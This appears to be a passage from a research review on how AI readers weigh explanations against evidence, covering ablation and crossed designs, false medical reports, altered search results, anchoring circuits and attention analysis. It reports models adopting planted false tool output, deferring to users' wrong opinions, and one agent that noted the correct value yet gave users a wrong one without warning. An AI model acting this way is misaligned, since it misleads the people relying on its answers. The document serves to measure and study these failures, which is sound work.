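Removal is the easiest test, but it can mislead when the two inputs contain the same information, because removing either one then changes little even though the reader would do badly without both. A safer test runs all four combinations of the two inputs: both, each one alone, and neither. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) did this in *ModaLens*, asking MedGemma-27B, a medical model, 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so guessing would score 50%.

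| | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Without the report | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| With the report | 77.0% | 71.7% |

The image raised the score by 16.5 percentage points when there was no report and lowered it by 5.3 points when there was one. A test that only removed the image from the full prompt would have missed that the model could use it. The correct answers in this dataset were extracted from the reports, so an answer that departs from the report counts as wrong even if it describes the X-ray better. The 5.3-point drop therefore doesn't show that the image misled the model.

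Removing an input can also change the task. When Lotfinia and colleagues took the X-ray away, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When they replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, three models said "no" whenever they answered such a question, so the only correct answers they kept were "no" answers. These tests show what a model does without an X-ray, but not how much it relied on the X-ray when it had one.

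Prompt length is another complication. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, tested models on difficult cases from medical journals and removed the patient's history and examination findings, leaving the images. The accuracy of Lingshu, a medical model, rose from 36.9% to 44.0%. When random tokens of the same length replaced the text, accuracy was 41.7%, so most of the improvement came from losing the text's content rather than from the shorter prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gains were only two or three cases out of 398.

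### Replacing the explanation with another case's

Another test is to replace the explanation with one from another case, which has the usual length, style and vocabulary but is unrelated to the evidence. The shuffled-evidence floor and the hard-negative explanations described earlier both rely on this mismatch. If the reader's answers stay the same after the swap, the reader either ignored the explanation or reacted only to the presence of one, as GPT-4.1 did on one text in the prior-score experiment.

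If the answers do change, the cause is less clear. The new explanation may support a different answer, or the reader may have detected that it doesn't fit the case, and this mismatch may have disrupted its answer. Researchers can distinguish these causes by using two replacements, one from a case with the same correct answer and one from a case with the opposite answer. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with X-rays, and the same design works for explanations. The table covers questions that each model originally answered correctly.

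| Model | Answers changed, new X-ray with the same correct answer | Answers changed, new X-ray with the opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Mistral reacted to the new X-ray without reading the finding from it. It changed its answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed, so the right-hand column alone would overstate its use of the X-ray. Gemma and Qwen did use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their answers when they should have changed all of them.

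### A false explanation over fixed evidence

The most direct test for harmful influence leaves the evidence unchanged and supplies an explanation for the wrong answer. *When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) did this with FundusExpert-1B, a small model for eye images. The model had to decide whether each of 100 retinal photographs showed a haemorrhage or drusen (yellow deposits). A commercial program outlined the lesion, and a sentence such as "Findings are suggestive of Drusen" gave either the right or the wrong diagnosis.

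| What the model received | Haemorrhages identified | Drusen identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| Photograph with outline | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| Outline and true sentence | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| Outline and false sentence | 26% | 66% | 46% |
| Outline, false sentence and step-by-step reasoning | 8% | 64% | 36% |

The false sentence reduced accuracy from 75% to 46%, even though the outline correctly marked the lesion. Park and Park describe this as text overriding the visual evidence, which happened for at least 29 of the 100 images. The model did not always follow the text, or it would have scored 0%. By the break-even formula from the second section, the sentences would help on average if they were right more than about 74% of the time.

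The experiment tested only one model, which had a billion parameters and did barely better than guessing when it had no help, so a stronger model might be misled less. No condition included the sentence without the outline, so we can't tell whether the outline gave any protection against the false claim.

Text can change a model's answer even if it makes no claim about the image. When Park and Park added a general description of what drusen look like, the model identified 22% of the haemorrhages instead of 34%. A general description of haemorrhages lowered its success rate on drusen from 82% to 72%. A false-explanation test needs a comparison with neutral text on the same subject, because just mentioning a diagnosis may account for part of the effect.

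The result also depends on how believable the false explanation is. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the search results that 14 models received while answering factual questions. On average, the models adopted a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, a made-up name or absurd number 36.9% of the time, and an answer to an unrelated question 12.6% of the time. A figure for how often a reader follows false explanations is therefore hard to interpret without examples of those explanations.

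When a model can't answer a question correctly on its own, relying on a search engine is reasonable, so adopting a wrong answer from one is not always over-reliance. Yang and colleagues also report an *override rate*, which covers only questions that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For plausible wrong answers, this rate was 56.4%. Some of these questions concerned facts that change quickly, where search results should often be more accurate than the model's memory, but the rate also exceeded 50% for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

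Even the override rate does not prove that the models trusted the tool too much, because they were right only 54.7% of the time without it, and real search results are usually more accurate than that. Like the earlier test of wrong labels on compliance messages, this test could detect only harmful flips.

### Changed evidence under a fixed explanation

The opposite test keeps the explanation and changes the evidence. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the explanation may be preventing the reader from using the evidence. But the reader might be unable to use the evidence anyway, so the test needs a second run without the explanation.

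Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient, and kept the report and question the same. MedGemma-27B changed its answer in 4.3% of 44,786 trials when it had the report and in 20.9% when it did not, so the report made the model much less sensitive to the image. According to the labels, the new X-ray changed the correct answer in about 21% of the trials. With the report and a slightly different prompt, the model changed its answer about as often in those trials (4.3%) as in the others (4.8%), so its few changes mostly did not depend on whether the finding had changed.

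The results differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Without the report, the model answered yes almost every time to five of the 14 questions, so its answers to those questions can't show whether the image matters. For two findings, the answers even changed less often without the report than with it.

In a smaller version with one question per X-ray, the researchers varied the text to see which part of the report was responsible.

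| Text given with the X-ray | Answers changed by a new X-ray |
|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| A sentence giving the correct answer | 3.1% |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1% |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
| Report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6% |

Unrelated text had a small effect, but most of the reduction came from the sentences that answered the question. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out that deferring to an accurate report may be rational, because a report is an expert's reading of the image.

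Replacing a whole image changes much more than the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased only the lesion and filled the gap with artificial background. As a control, they made a similar edit elsewhere in the image, so that a model would gain nothing by detecting editing alone. Nine commercial models had correctly reported the finding on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. After the erasure, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. The models were given no report, which shows that an answer can stay the same when the evidence changes, even without a misleading explanation.

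Models can also learn to do well on edited images without improving on real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B on edited images, and it reported the finding in only 9.6% of the images from which the finding had been erased. But on 103 pairs of real, unedited colonoscopy images, it was no more sensitive to the lesion than the model it was built from.

### Crossing the two inputs

The false-explanation and changed-evidence tests each cover part of a larger design. In the full design, the evidence and the explanation each support one of two answers, and the reader sees all four combinations. In an example with invented numbers, a reader receives sensor readings from a machine and an explainer's description of them, then gives the probability that the machine has a fault.

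| | Explanation indicates a fault | Explanation indicates no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence indicates a fault | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Evidence indicates no fault | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The effect of each input is the average change in probability when that input changes and the other stays the same:

- explanation: [(0.95 − 0.40) + (0.70 − 0.08)] / 2 = 0.585
- evidence: [(0.95 − 0.70) + (0.40 − 0.08)] / 2 = 0.285

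The explanation has about twice the effect of the evidence. If the reader gave only yes-or-no answers, the evidence would seem to have no effect, because its answer matches the explanation in both cases where the two conflict. It is therefore better to record probabilities where possible. In the original version of the X-ray test with the report present, the log-odds of "yes" moved by more than 0.5 in 32% of trials, but the answer changed in only 4.7%.

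The example doesn't show whether the reader relies too heavily on the explanation. Changing the explanation shifts the reader's log-odds by about 3.3, and changing the evidence shifts them by about 2.1, whatever the other input is. By the rule in the second section, these weights would be right if the explainer were correct 84% of the time, the reader's interpretation of the sensor data were correct 74% of the time, and their errors were independent. If the explainer were correct only 70% of the time, the same reader would be giving the explanation about twice its proper weight.

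*Selective Modality Shifting* applies the crossed design to medical images. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, testing six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans. They replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image made little difference, but replacing the text made the models do far worse than guessing. Qwen-2 VL went from right to wrong on more than three quarters of all the X-ray cases. The models' confidence also became less reliable, and for some models the more confident answers were less likely to be right.

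*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) repeated the X-ray test with newer models on 1,000 cases, half of them normal.

| Model | Matching image and text | Text replaced | Image replaced | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

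The correct answer is the diagnosis that goes with the image when the text is new, and with the text when the image is new. In both cases the model sees an image and a text that disagree, so an answer counted as right in one column would be wrong in the other. The two columns must therefore add up to about 100% and are not separate pieces of evidence.

Because the cases were evenly divided, these accuracies are enough to calculate the average effects. For GPT-5, replacing the text changed the probability of answering "abnormal" by 0.65, and replacing the image changed it by 0.01. A model that used only the text and was right 83% of the time would score 17% with the text replaced and 83% with the image replaced, almost exactly GPT-5's scores.

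Restrepo and colleagues treat this as over-reliance because the image is the primary evidence in radiology. But GPT-5 was right much more often from the text than from the image, so on these figures it should usually follow the text when the two conflict. The text also had an unfair advantage, since the labels came from reports. The experiment shows convincingly that the text determined the answers, but only independent readings of the images would show how often relying on the text is a mistake.

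### Flips that cancel

The change in accuracy is the share of cases that flip from wrong to right minus the share that flip from right to wrong. In this invented example with 100 cases, the two shares are equal, so accuracy does not change.

| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the explanation | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Wrong without the explanation | 15 | 10 | 25 |
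| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The explanation changed the outcome in 30 cases, but accuracy is 75% in both conditions, so someone who saw only the accuracy figure would think the reader had ignored the explanation. The changes matter if the harmful ones fall on the more serious cases, or if someone could prevent them without losing the helpful ones.

A flip rate depends on which cases the flips are divided by. The 15 harmful flips are 15% of all cases but 20% of the cases the reader originally got right. The 15 helpful flips are 60% of the cases it originally got wrong. The first study of Selective Modality Shifting divided harmful flips by all cases, while the second gives a formula that divides them by the originally correct cases, so their figures are not comparable. The second study's figures also don't fit its formula. It reports a rate of 62% for GPT-5, but accuracy can't fall from 83%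 to 18% unless at least 78% of the originally correct answers flip.

Some flips would have happened without the explanation, and researchers can estimate how many by running the reader twice without it. If five cases flip in each direction between those runs, only about ten of the 15 harmful flips are due to the explanation.

### When the explanation comes from the evidence

The crossed design treats the evidence and the explanation as separate inputs. In a working system, the explainer usually computes the explanation from the evidence, so a change in the evidence can reach the reader by two routes: directly, and through a different explanation. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows how to separate such routes. Applied to a reader and an explainer, the definitions are:

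- The *total effect* is the change in the answer when the evidence changes and the explainer writes a new explanation.
- The *controlled direct effect* is the change when the evidence changes but the explanation stays fixed at some chosen text.
- The *natural direct effect* is the change when the evidence changes but the reader keeps the explanation of the original evidence.
- The *natural indirect effect*, or mediated effect, is the change when the evidence stays the same but the reader receives the explanation of the changed evidence.

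Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To separate the natural effects, a researcher would need to know how much aspirin each patient would take with and without the drug, but can rarely test the same patient both ways. With models, the researcher can easily run the explainer on both versions of the evidence, then give the reader each explanation with each version.

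Let x\* be the original evidence, x the changed evidence, z an explanation and Y the reader's probability of a fault. If nothing else influences both the explanation and the answer, then

natural direct effect = Σ [E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x\*, z)] P(z | x\*)

natural indirect effect = Σ E(Y | x\*, z) [P(z | x) − P(z | x\*)]

where both sums run over the possible explanations. Suppose that the explainer in the machine example reports a fault 80% of the time when the evidence indicates one and 10% of the time when it does not. Changing the evidence from "no fault" to "fault" then has these effects:

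- total: (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40) − (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.698
- natural direct: 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.70) + 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.08) = 0.313
- natural indirect: (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.70 − 0.08) = 0.434

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.747, more than the total, because each input has a smaller effect when the other already indicates a fault. The share of the effect that goes through the explanation therefore depends on the calculation. Dividing the indirect effect by the total gives 62%, while subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves 55%.

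An explanation can strongly influence the reader even when the indirect effect is small. If the explainer reported a fault half the time regardless of the evidence, the indirect effect would be zero, because the explanation would carry no information about the evidence. The explanation would still move the reader by 0.585 on average, and all of that influence would be noise. Researchers need the crossed test to measure how strongly the explanation affects the reader, and the mediation test to measure how much of the evidence's influence passes through the explanation.

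*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on models that write their own intermediate notes. The model fills in a checklist or traces a program step by step, then gives a final answer that should follow from the notes by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the notes without changing the original input and checked whether the answer changed as the rule required.

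The result depended on whether the model had another way to reach the answer. When Qwen3-235B graded chemistry answers with a checklist, it gave the score implied by its notes 83% of the time both before and after the edits. When it predicted a program's output, its answer matched its notes 74% of the time before the edits and only 17% afterwards. It could apparently work out the output from the program itself, so its earlier answers had matched the notes without depending on them.

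Models were usually more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected it. But Somov and colleagues could only correct notes that were already wrong, and those cases were probably harder. A model can also fail to follow the notes because it miscalculates. When the model only had to pass the notes to a program that applied the rule, most of the gap between its behaviour before and after the edits disappeared.

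### Why asking the reader is not enough

The reader's own account of which input it used is not sufficient evidence, though asking for it would be much simpler. Tapwal and colleagues' experiment with labelled summaries, described earlier, shows why. The judges, five small open models, also explained their verdicts. In most of the tests, the same model had written both summaries, which were paraphrases with the same meaning, so the authorship labels gave no useful information about quality.

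The researchers then looked at cases in which swapping the labels did not change the verdict. Since the texts were also unchanged, an accurate explanation should have stayed roughly the same. Instead, the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. The alignment score, which measures how often an explanation's wording matches the label's description better than the opposite one, was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. For Mistral and Llama, a meaningless badge influenced the wording about as much as a real label did.

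It is hard to tell how much the explanations changed. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, explanations that far apart would be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. They also report no margins of error, and larger judges may behave differently.

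The verdicts were also unstable. Under the ordinary procedures, judges changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts when they first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones. It is not surprising that a label could decide a verdict, because a judge has little reason to prefer either of two paraphrases. But few of these judges' explanations would have shown a user that the label had decided it.

A reader can also state good reasons and then not act on them. In some of the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent questioned the altered tool output and mentioned the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

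## Signs in token probabilities and activations

A language model's own account of how it reached a verdict is unreliable, but researchers can sometimes get more direct evidence of what influenced the verdict. They can see the probabilities that some models assign to possible answers, and they can inspect and change the activations of open models.

### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but its output usually shows only the token it picked. An explanation can change these probabilities a lot without changing the most likely answer. In this invented example, a model grades an essay from 1 to 5, with and without an explanation that criticises it.

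| Grade | Probability without the explanation | Probability with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% |

The most likely grade is 3 both times, but the expected grade, which weights each grade by its probability, falls from 3.10 to 2.66. A reader that samples its grade would give a 2 more than twice as often. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Here it is (0.24 + 0.04 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.24, so 24% of the probability moved from some grades to others.

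*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured shifts of this kind in six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts followed Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment but asked for the percentages of other groups, such as Asian countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% instead of sampling one.

The higher anchor raised the expected answer in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and prompt. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment, which used a different question. The test used only five questions, so the results may not hold for others.

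### Dividing the credit between evidence and explanation

*Shapley values*, the basis of the SHAP scores mentioned earlier, divide a change in a model's output among the parts of its input. To compute them exactly, researchers run the model with every combination of the parts, then average each part's effect on the output over all the orders in which the parts could be added to the prompt.

This takes four runs when there are two parts, evidence and explanation. In this invented example, the reader estimates the probability that a machine has a fault.

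| What the reader receives | Probability of a fault | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 |
| Evidence only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Explanation only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Both | 80% | 1.39 |

Each part can enter first or second, so its Shapley value is the average of two differences:

- explanation: ½ × [(2.20 − 0) + (1.39 − (−1.39))] = 2.49
- evidence: ½ × [(−1.39 − 0) + (1.39 − 2.20)] = −1.10

The two values add up to 1.39, the difference between the log-odds with both parts and with neither. The explanation pushes the reader towards "fault" more than twice as strongly as the evidence pushes it away. Like the tests in the previous section, these values measure the explanation's influence but not whether it is excessive. They are also averages, so they don't show that the evidence moves the reader by 1.39 on its own but only 0.81 when the explanation is there.

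Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison with the anchor, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. Including or omitting each field gives 16 combinations. The study uses *Banzhaf values*, which give equal weight to every combination of the other fields. With four fields, a Shapley value gives half its weight to two cases, adding a field to an empty prompt and adding it to a prompt that already has all the others, while a Banzhaf value gives them a quarter. With two fields, these are the only cases, so the two methods give the same result.

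The anchor's Banzhaf value often did not match its effect on the answers. For GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the expected answer in all ten pairs of prompts but lowered the anchor's average Banzhaf value in eight. This is probably because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the values over all 101 answers. If an anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amount, its average value is zero, however strong the bias. On one question about French-speaking countries, Gemma-2B's expected answer rose by 36 points while the anchor's average value hardly changed.

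When a reader has an explanation, it is therefore better to apply the method to the log-odds between two answers, as in the machine example. Removing fields can also produce strange prompts. Without the anchor, the model reads that a wheel landed on nothing, and a reader with neither evidence nor explanation has no real task.

### Tracing an anchor through the model

Shapley and Banzhaf values treat the model as a black box. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal parts that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct number, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, they replaced the slot machine's number with a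 string of Xs that had the same number of tokens.

Their measure compares two options:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

A *logit* is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so m is the log-odds of the correct option against the anchor option. The anchor lowered m in all four models. With high anchors, m fell by an average of 1.41 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a drop of that size cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were.

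The measure tracks anchoring only roughly. Its correlation with the shift in the expected answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, depending on the model and anchor. The measure would also fall if the correct option lost support to a third option.

Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network. Its components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Its connections are the routes by which one component's output reaches a later component. They tested them as follows:

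1. Run the model on the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record how each component's output differs.
2. Multiply each difference by the gradient of m, which gives an estimate of how much that difference changes m. For a connection, use the gradient at the component that receives the output. The most accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.
3. Keep the highest-scoring components or connections at their control values, and give everything else its values from the anchored run.
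4. Measure how much of the difference in m between the two prompts the kept part preserves.

The last step matters because the scores in step 2 are only estimates. The researchers repeated the last step for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarised the results as a recovery score between 0 and 1. The table gives each figure for low anchors first, then for high anchors.

| Model | Average change in m | Recovery with components | Recovery with connections |
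|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.705 / 0.657 | 0.971 / 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.650 / 0.627 | 0.962 / 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.714 / 0.626 | 0.936 / 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.657 / 0.602 | 0.915 / 0.953 |

Random sets of connections scored 0.25 to 0.33. Connections probably did better than components because each component sends its output to many others, and only some of those routes carry the anchor's influence, so keeping a whole component also keeps irrelevant routes. Earlier research found the same advantage on tasks other than anchoring. For the base Llama model, the recovery scores were high, but the effect they measure was very small.

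Low and high anchors acted through much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% were shared, and connections chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

Training a model to follow instructions changed the routes more. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B preserved 92% of the difference in m, but the set chosen from its instruction-tuned version preserved only 29%. But such small sets gave erratic results. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the connections chosen for low anchors preserved 41% of the low-anchor effect, while those chosen for high anchors preserved 81% of that same effect.

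### Early or late layers

The important connections also started in different places in the two families, mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. By contrast, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, concluded that anchoring in language models is shallow, meaning it happens in the early layers.

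Huang and colleagues used ten questions from SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions they wrote with help from DeepSeek-R1. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally, then again with noise added to important words, including the anchor. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activation at one word and layer, to see how far the model's prediction returned to normal. Restoring activations at the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" moved the prediction back toward normal only before the middle layers.

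The two studies' measurements are compatible for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model whose layers both examined. But the general claim about language models doesn't fit the Qwen results, and one model and ten questions aren't enough to support it.

The methods also measure different things. Restoring the activation at the anchor shows how long the model relies on the information stored there. Once a later position has that information, restoring the anchor makes little difference, but the anchor can still influence the answer through that later position.

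Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a similar sequence in the same Llama model when the prompt contained a user's wrong opinion instead of a number. In a run with the opinion, they replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the one from a run without it. This began to restore the right answer at around layer 12 of 32. In a control without an opinion, they swapped the letters of two answer options, and the same replacement had an effect only from layer 17. The opinion therefore seems to reach the last position several layers before the model selects an answer.

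### How common anchoring was and what reduced it

In 60 of the SynAnchors questions, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor number, then estimates it. In the other 40, an irrelevant number comes before the question. Huang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per condition and counted a question as anchored if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and large enough. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it answers, to about 60% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

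These shares depend on the thresholds. For the first kind of question, the medians had to differ by more than 0.4 times the distance between the anchors, so Tversky and Kahneman's result of 0.36 would not count. For irrelevant numbers, an average change of more than 20% was enough, even if the answers moved away from the anchor.

Huang and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce anchoring. The table gives the share of anchored questions.

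| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second attempt at the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the last layer with an earlier one (two versions) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
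| Anti-DP, which asks for independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only Anti-DP on Llama reduced anchoring substantially. In Anti-DP, the model is told to work out how it would judge the question without a reference value, using up to 128 tokens, and then to answer again. This reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. But it increased anchoring on irrelevant numbers from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen.

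Most of the other differences are only a few questions in size. The fine-tuning figures understate any effect because they include the original results for the questions used in training. Background facts may have made Llama perform worse because they often contain numbers.

### Confidence and resistance

A model's probabilities before it sees an explanation might help predict how easily the explanation will sway it. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this using irrelevant numbers as anchors, with 50 questions and six models from the Qwen and Llama families. They measured certainty as the highest probability a model gave to any of nine answers without an anchor, and the anchor's effect as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities with and without it.

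More certain models moved less. A one-standard-deviation increase in certainty was associated with a drop of 0.037 in the distance moved, or 0.052 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. After controlling for certainty, the accuracy of the original estimate made no significant difference (p = 0.48 and 0.74). The main results held in a repeat with 99 questions.

The link appeared weak in base models (−0.012) and stronger after further training, by 0.072 for instruction-tuned models and 0.054 for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The base-model figure is weak partly because it combines models with different confidence scales. Within the base Llama model, the figure was −0.055, about the same as in its instruction-tuned version. Certainty should therefore be compared only within a single model.

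Part of the link also comes from measuring change in probabilities. Suppose an anchor lowers the log-odds of the top answer by 1. A probability of 50% falls to 27%, but a probability of 95% falls only to 87%. The more certain model appears to resist the anchor better, although the anchor moved both by the same amount on the log-odds scale used earlier to define over-reliance.

The distance also includes changes in any direction. With low anchors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved towards the anchor on only half of the questions, so its certainty may predict how stable its answers are in general rather than how well they resist anchors.

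For a reader with an explanation, low confidence could indicate which answers are most likely to change, though not which changes are mistakes.

### From irrelevant numbers to arguments

Most of this evidence concerns numbers unrelated to the question, so applying it to explanations is an inference. Research on opinions and arguments is closer to the case of an explainer.

Chen and colleagues found a small set of attention heads in Llama that carried the user's opinion. Switching them off removed much of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. The heads that mattered were mostly the same when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing a letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads weakened the original answer. If a vague challenge and a stated opinion work through different heads,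 an irrelevant number and a detailed explanation may well work through different heads too.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 questions that it answered correctly with high confidence on its own. They gave it wrong arguments from three other models, either persuasive or deliberately weak, and varied where in the conversation the arguments appeared.

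| Where the arguments appeared | Answers that became wrong, persuasive arguments | Answers that became wrong, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The model's own earlier messages | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| The output of a tool | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The quality of the arguments made a large difference when they appeared in the user's message, but when they appeared as the output of a tool, which is how explanations often reach an agent, even nearly nonsensical arguments changed almost every answer. The prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to answer without first examining the arguments in writing.

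When Kumarappan and Mujoo inserted activations from a run without the arguments, the right answer returned between layers 14 and 18, and from layer 18 onwards the replacement restored 96% of its lost probability. These layers are close to those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But in both studies, the wrong text conflicted with what the model had learned in training. A model that also has the raw evidence has a competing source in the prompt, so an explanation could influence it through a different mechanism.

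### Why attention is not enough

It is tempting to measure how much attention a reader pays to an explanation, since every attention head computes a weight for each earlier position in the text. But the head's output is

output = Σ (weight on position j) × (value vector at position j)

The value vector at each position contains the information that an attention head takes from that position. A head can give an explanation a large attention weight but take little useful information from it, or the head's output may not affect the answer. After the first layer, a position also contains information from earlier positions. An explanation that comes before the evidence can therefore change how the model represents the evidence, and attention to the evidence then carries some of the explanation's influence.

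*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 that cast doubt on attention weights as an explanation of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing those with low attention sometimes changed the result completely. These findings are still in dispute. As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the results don't fully rule out attention as an explanation, and most of the early work used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

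More recently, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a model for a number theory task. The model paid the most attention to the inputs for the primes 11 and 13. But when the researchers replaced activations to test each input's effect, 31 had the largest effect and 11 was not among the top ten. The model had paid almost no attention to 31. Attention correctly indicated that primes were important, but not which ones mattered most.

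Attention is better evidence when changing it also changes the answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model got wrong because of a persuasive passage. In a Llama 3 model, one attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. Replacing this head's whole output with its output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points. Replacing only its attention weights raised it by 42 points, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended.

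The head mainly copied whichever answer option it attended to. Heads in earlier layers had attended to the keywords in the passage and changed how the model represented the options, which shifted the later head's attention towards the wrong one. Someone who checked only how much the later head attended to the passage could have missed the passage's influence.

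## Checking the evidence and other remedies

A remedy can improve the explanation, change the order of the reader's steps, give the reader access to the evidence, or change how the reader weighs the information it has. The right choice depends on whether the problem is in the explanation or in the reader.

### Adding what the explanation leaves out

Some remedies described earlier target false content. Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims, and checks at each handoff removed wrong numbers. Omissions are harder to catch because the text contains no error to find. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested the simple fix of including a tool's limits in its output.

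The tools belonged to a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York used for a historical archive. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the date search returned at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool searched only the first million characters of a text, but its output indicated that it had searched the full text. An early draft of the same tool gave estimated page numbers without marking them as estimates. Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output didn't show which one a number came from.

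Jeffries wrote ten test cases for each problem and gave three models the same tool results in either the original or a repaired wording. In a second test, three models judged whether the output supported a false answer Jeffries wrote.

| Missing from the original output | Models' answers with unsupported claims | False answers accepted by verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The search limit | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
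| The total number of matches | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system was used | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

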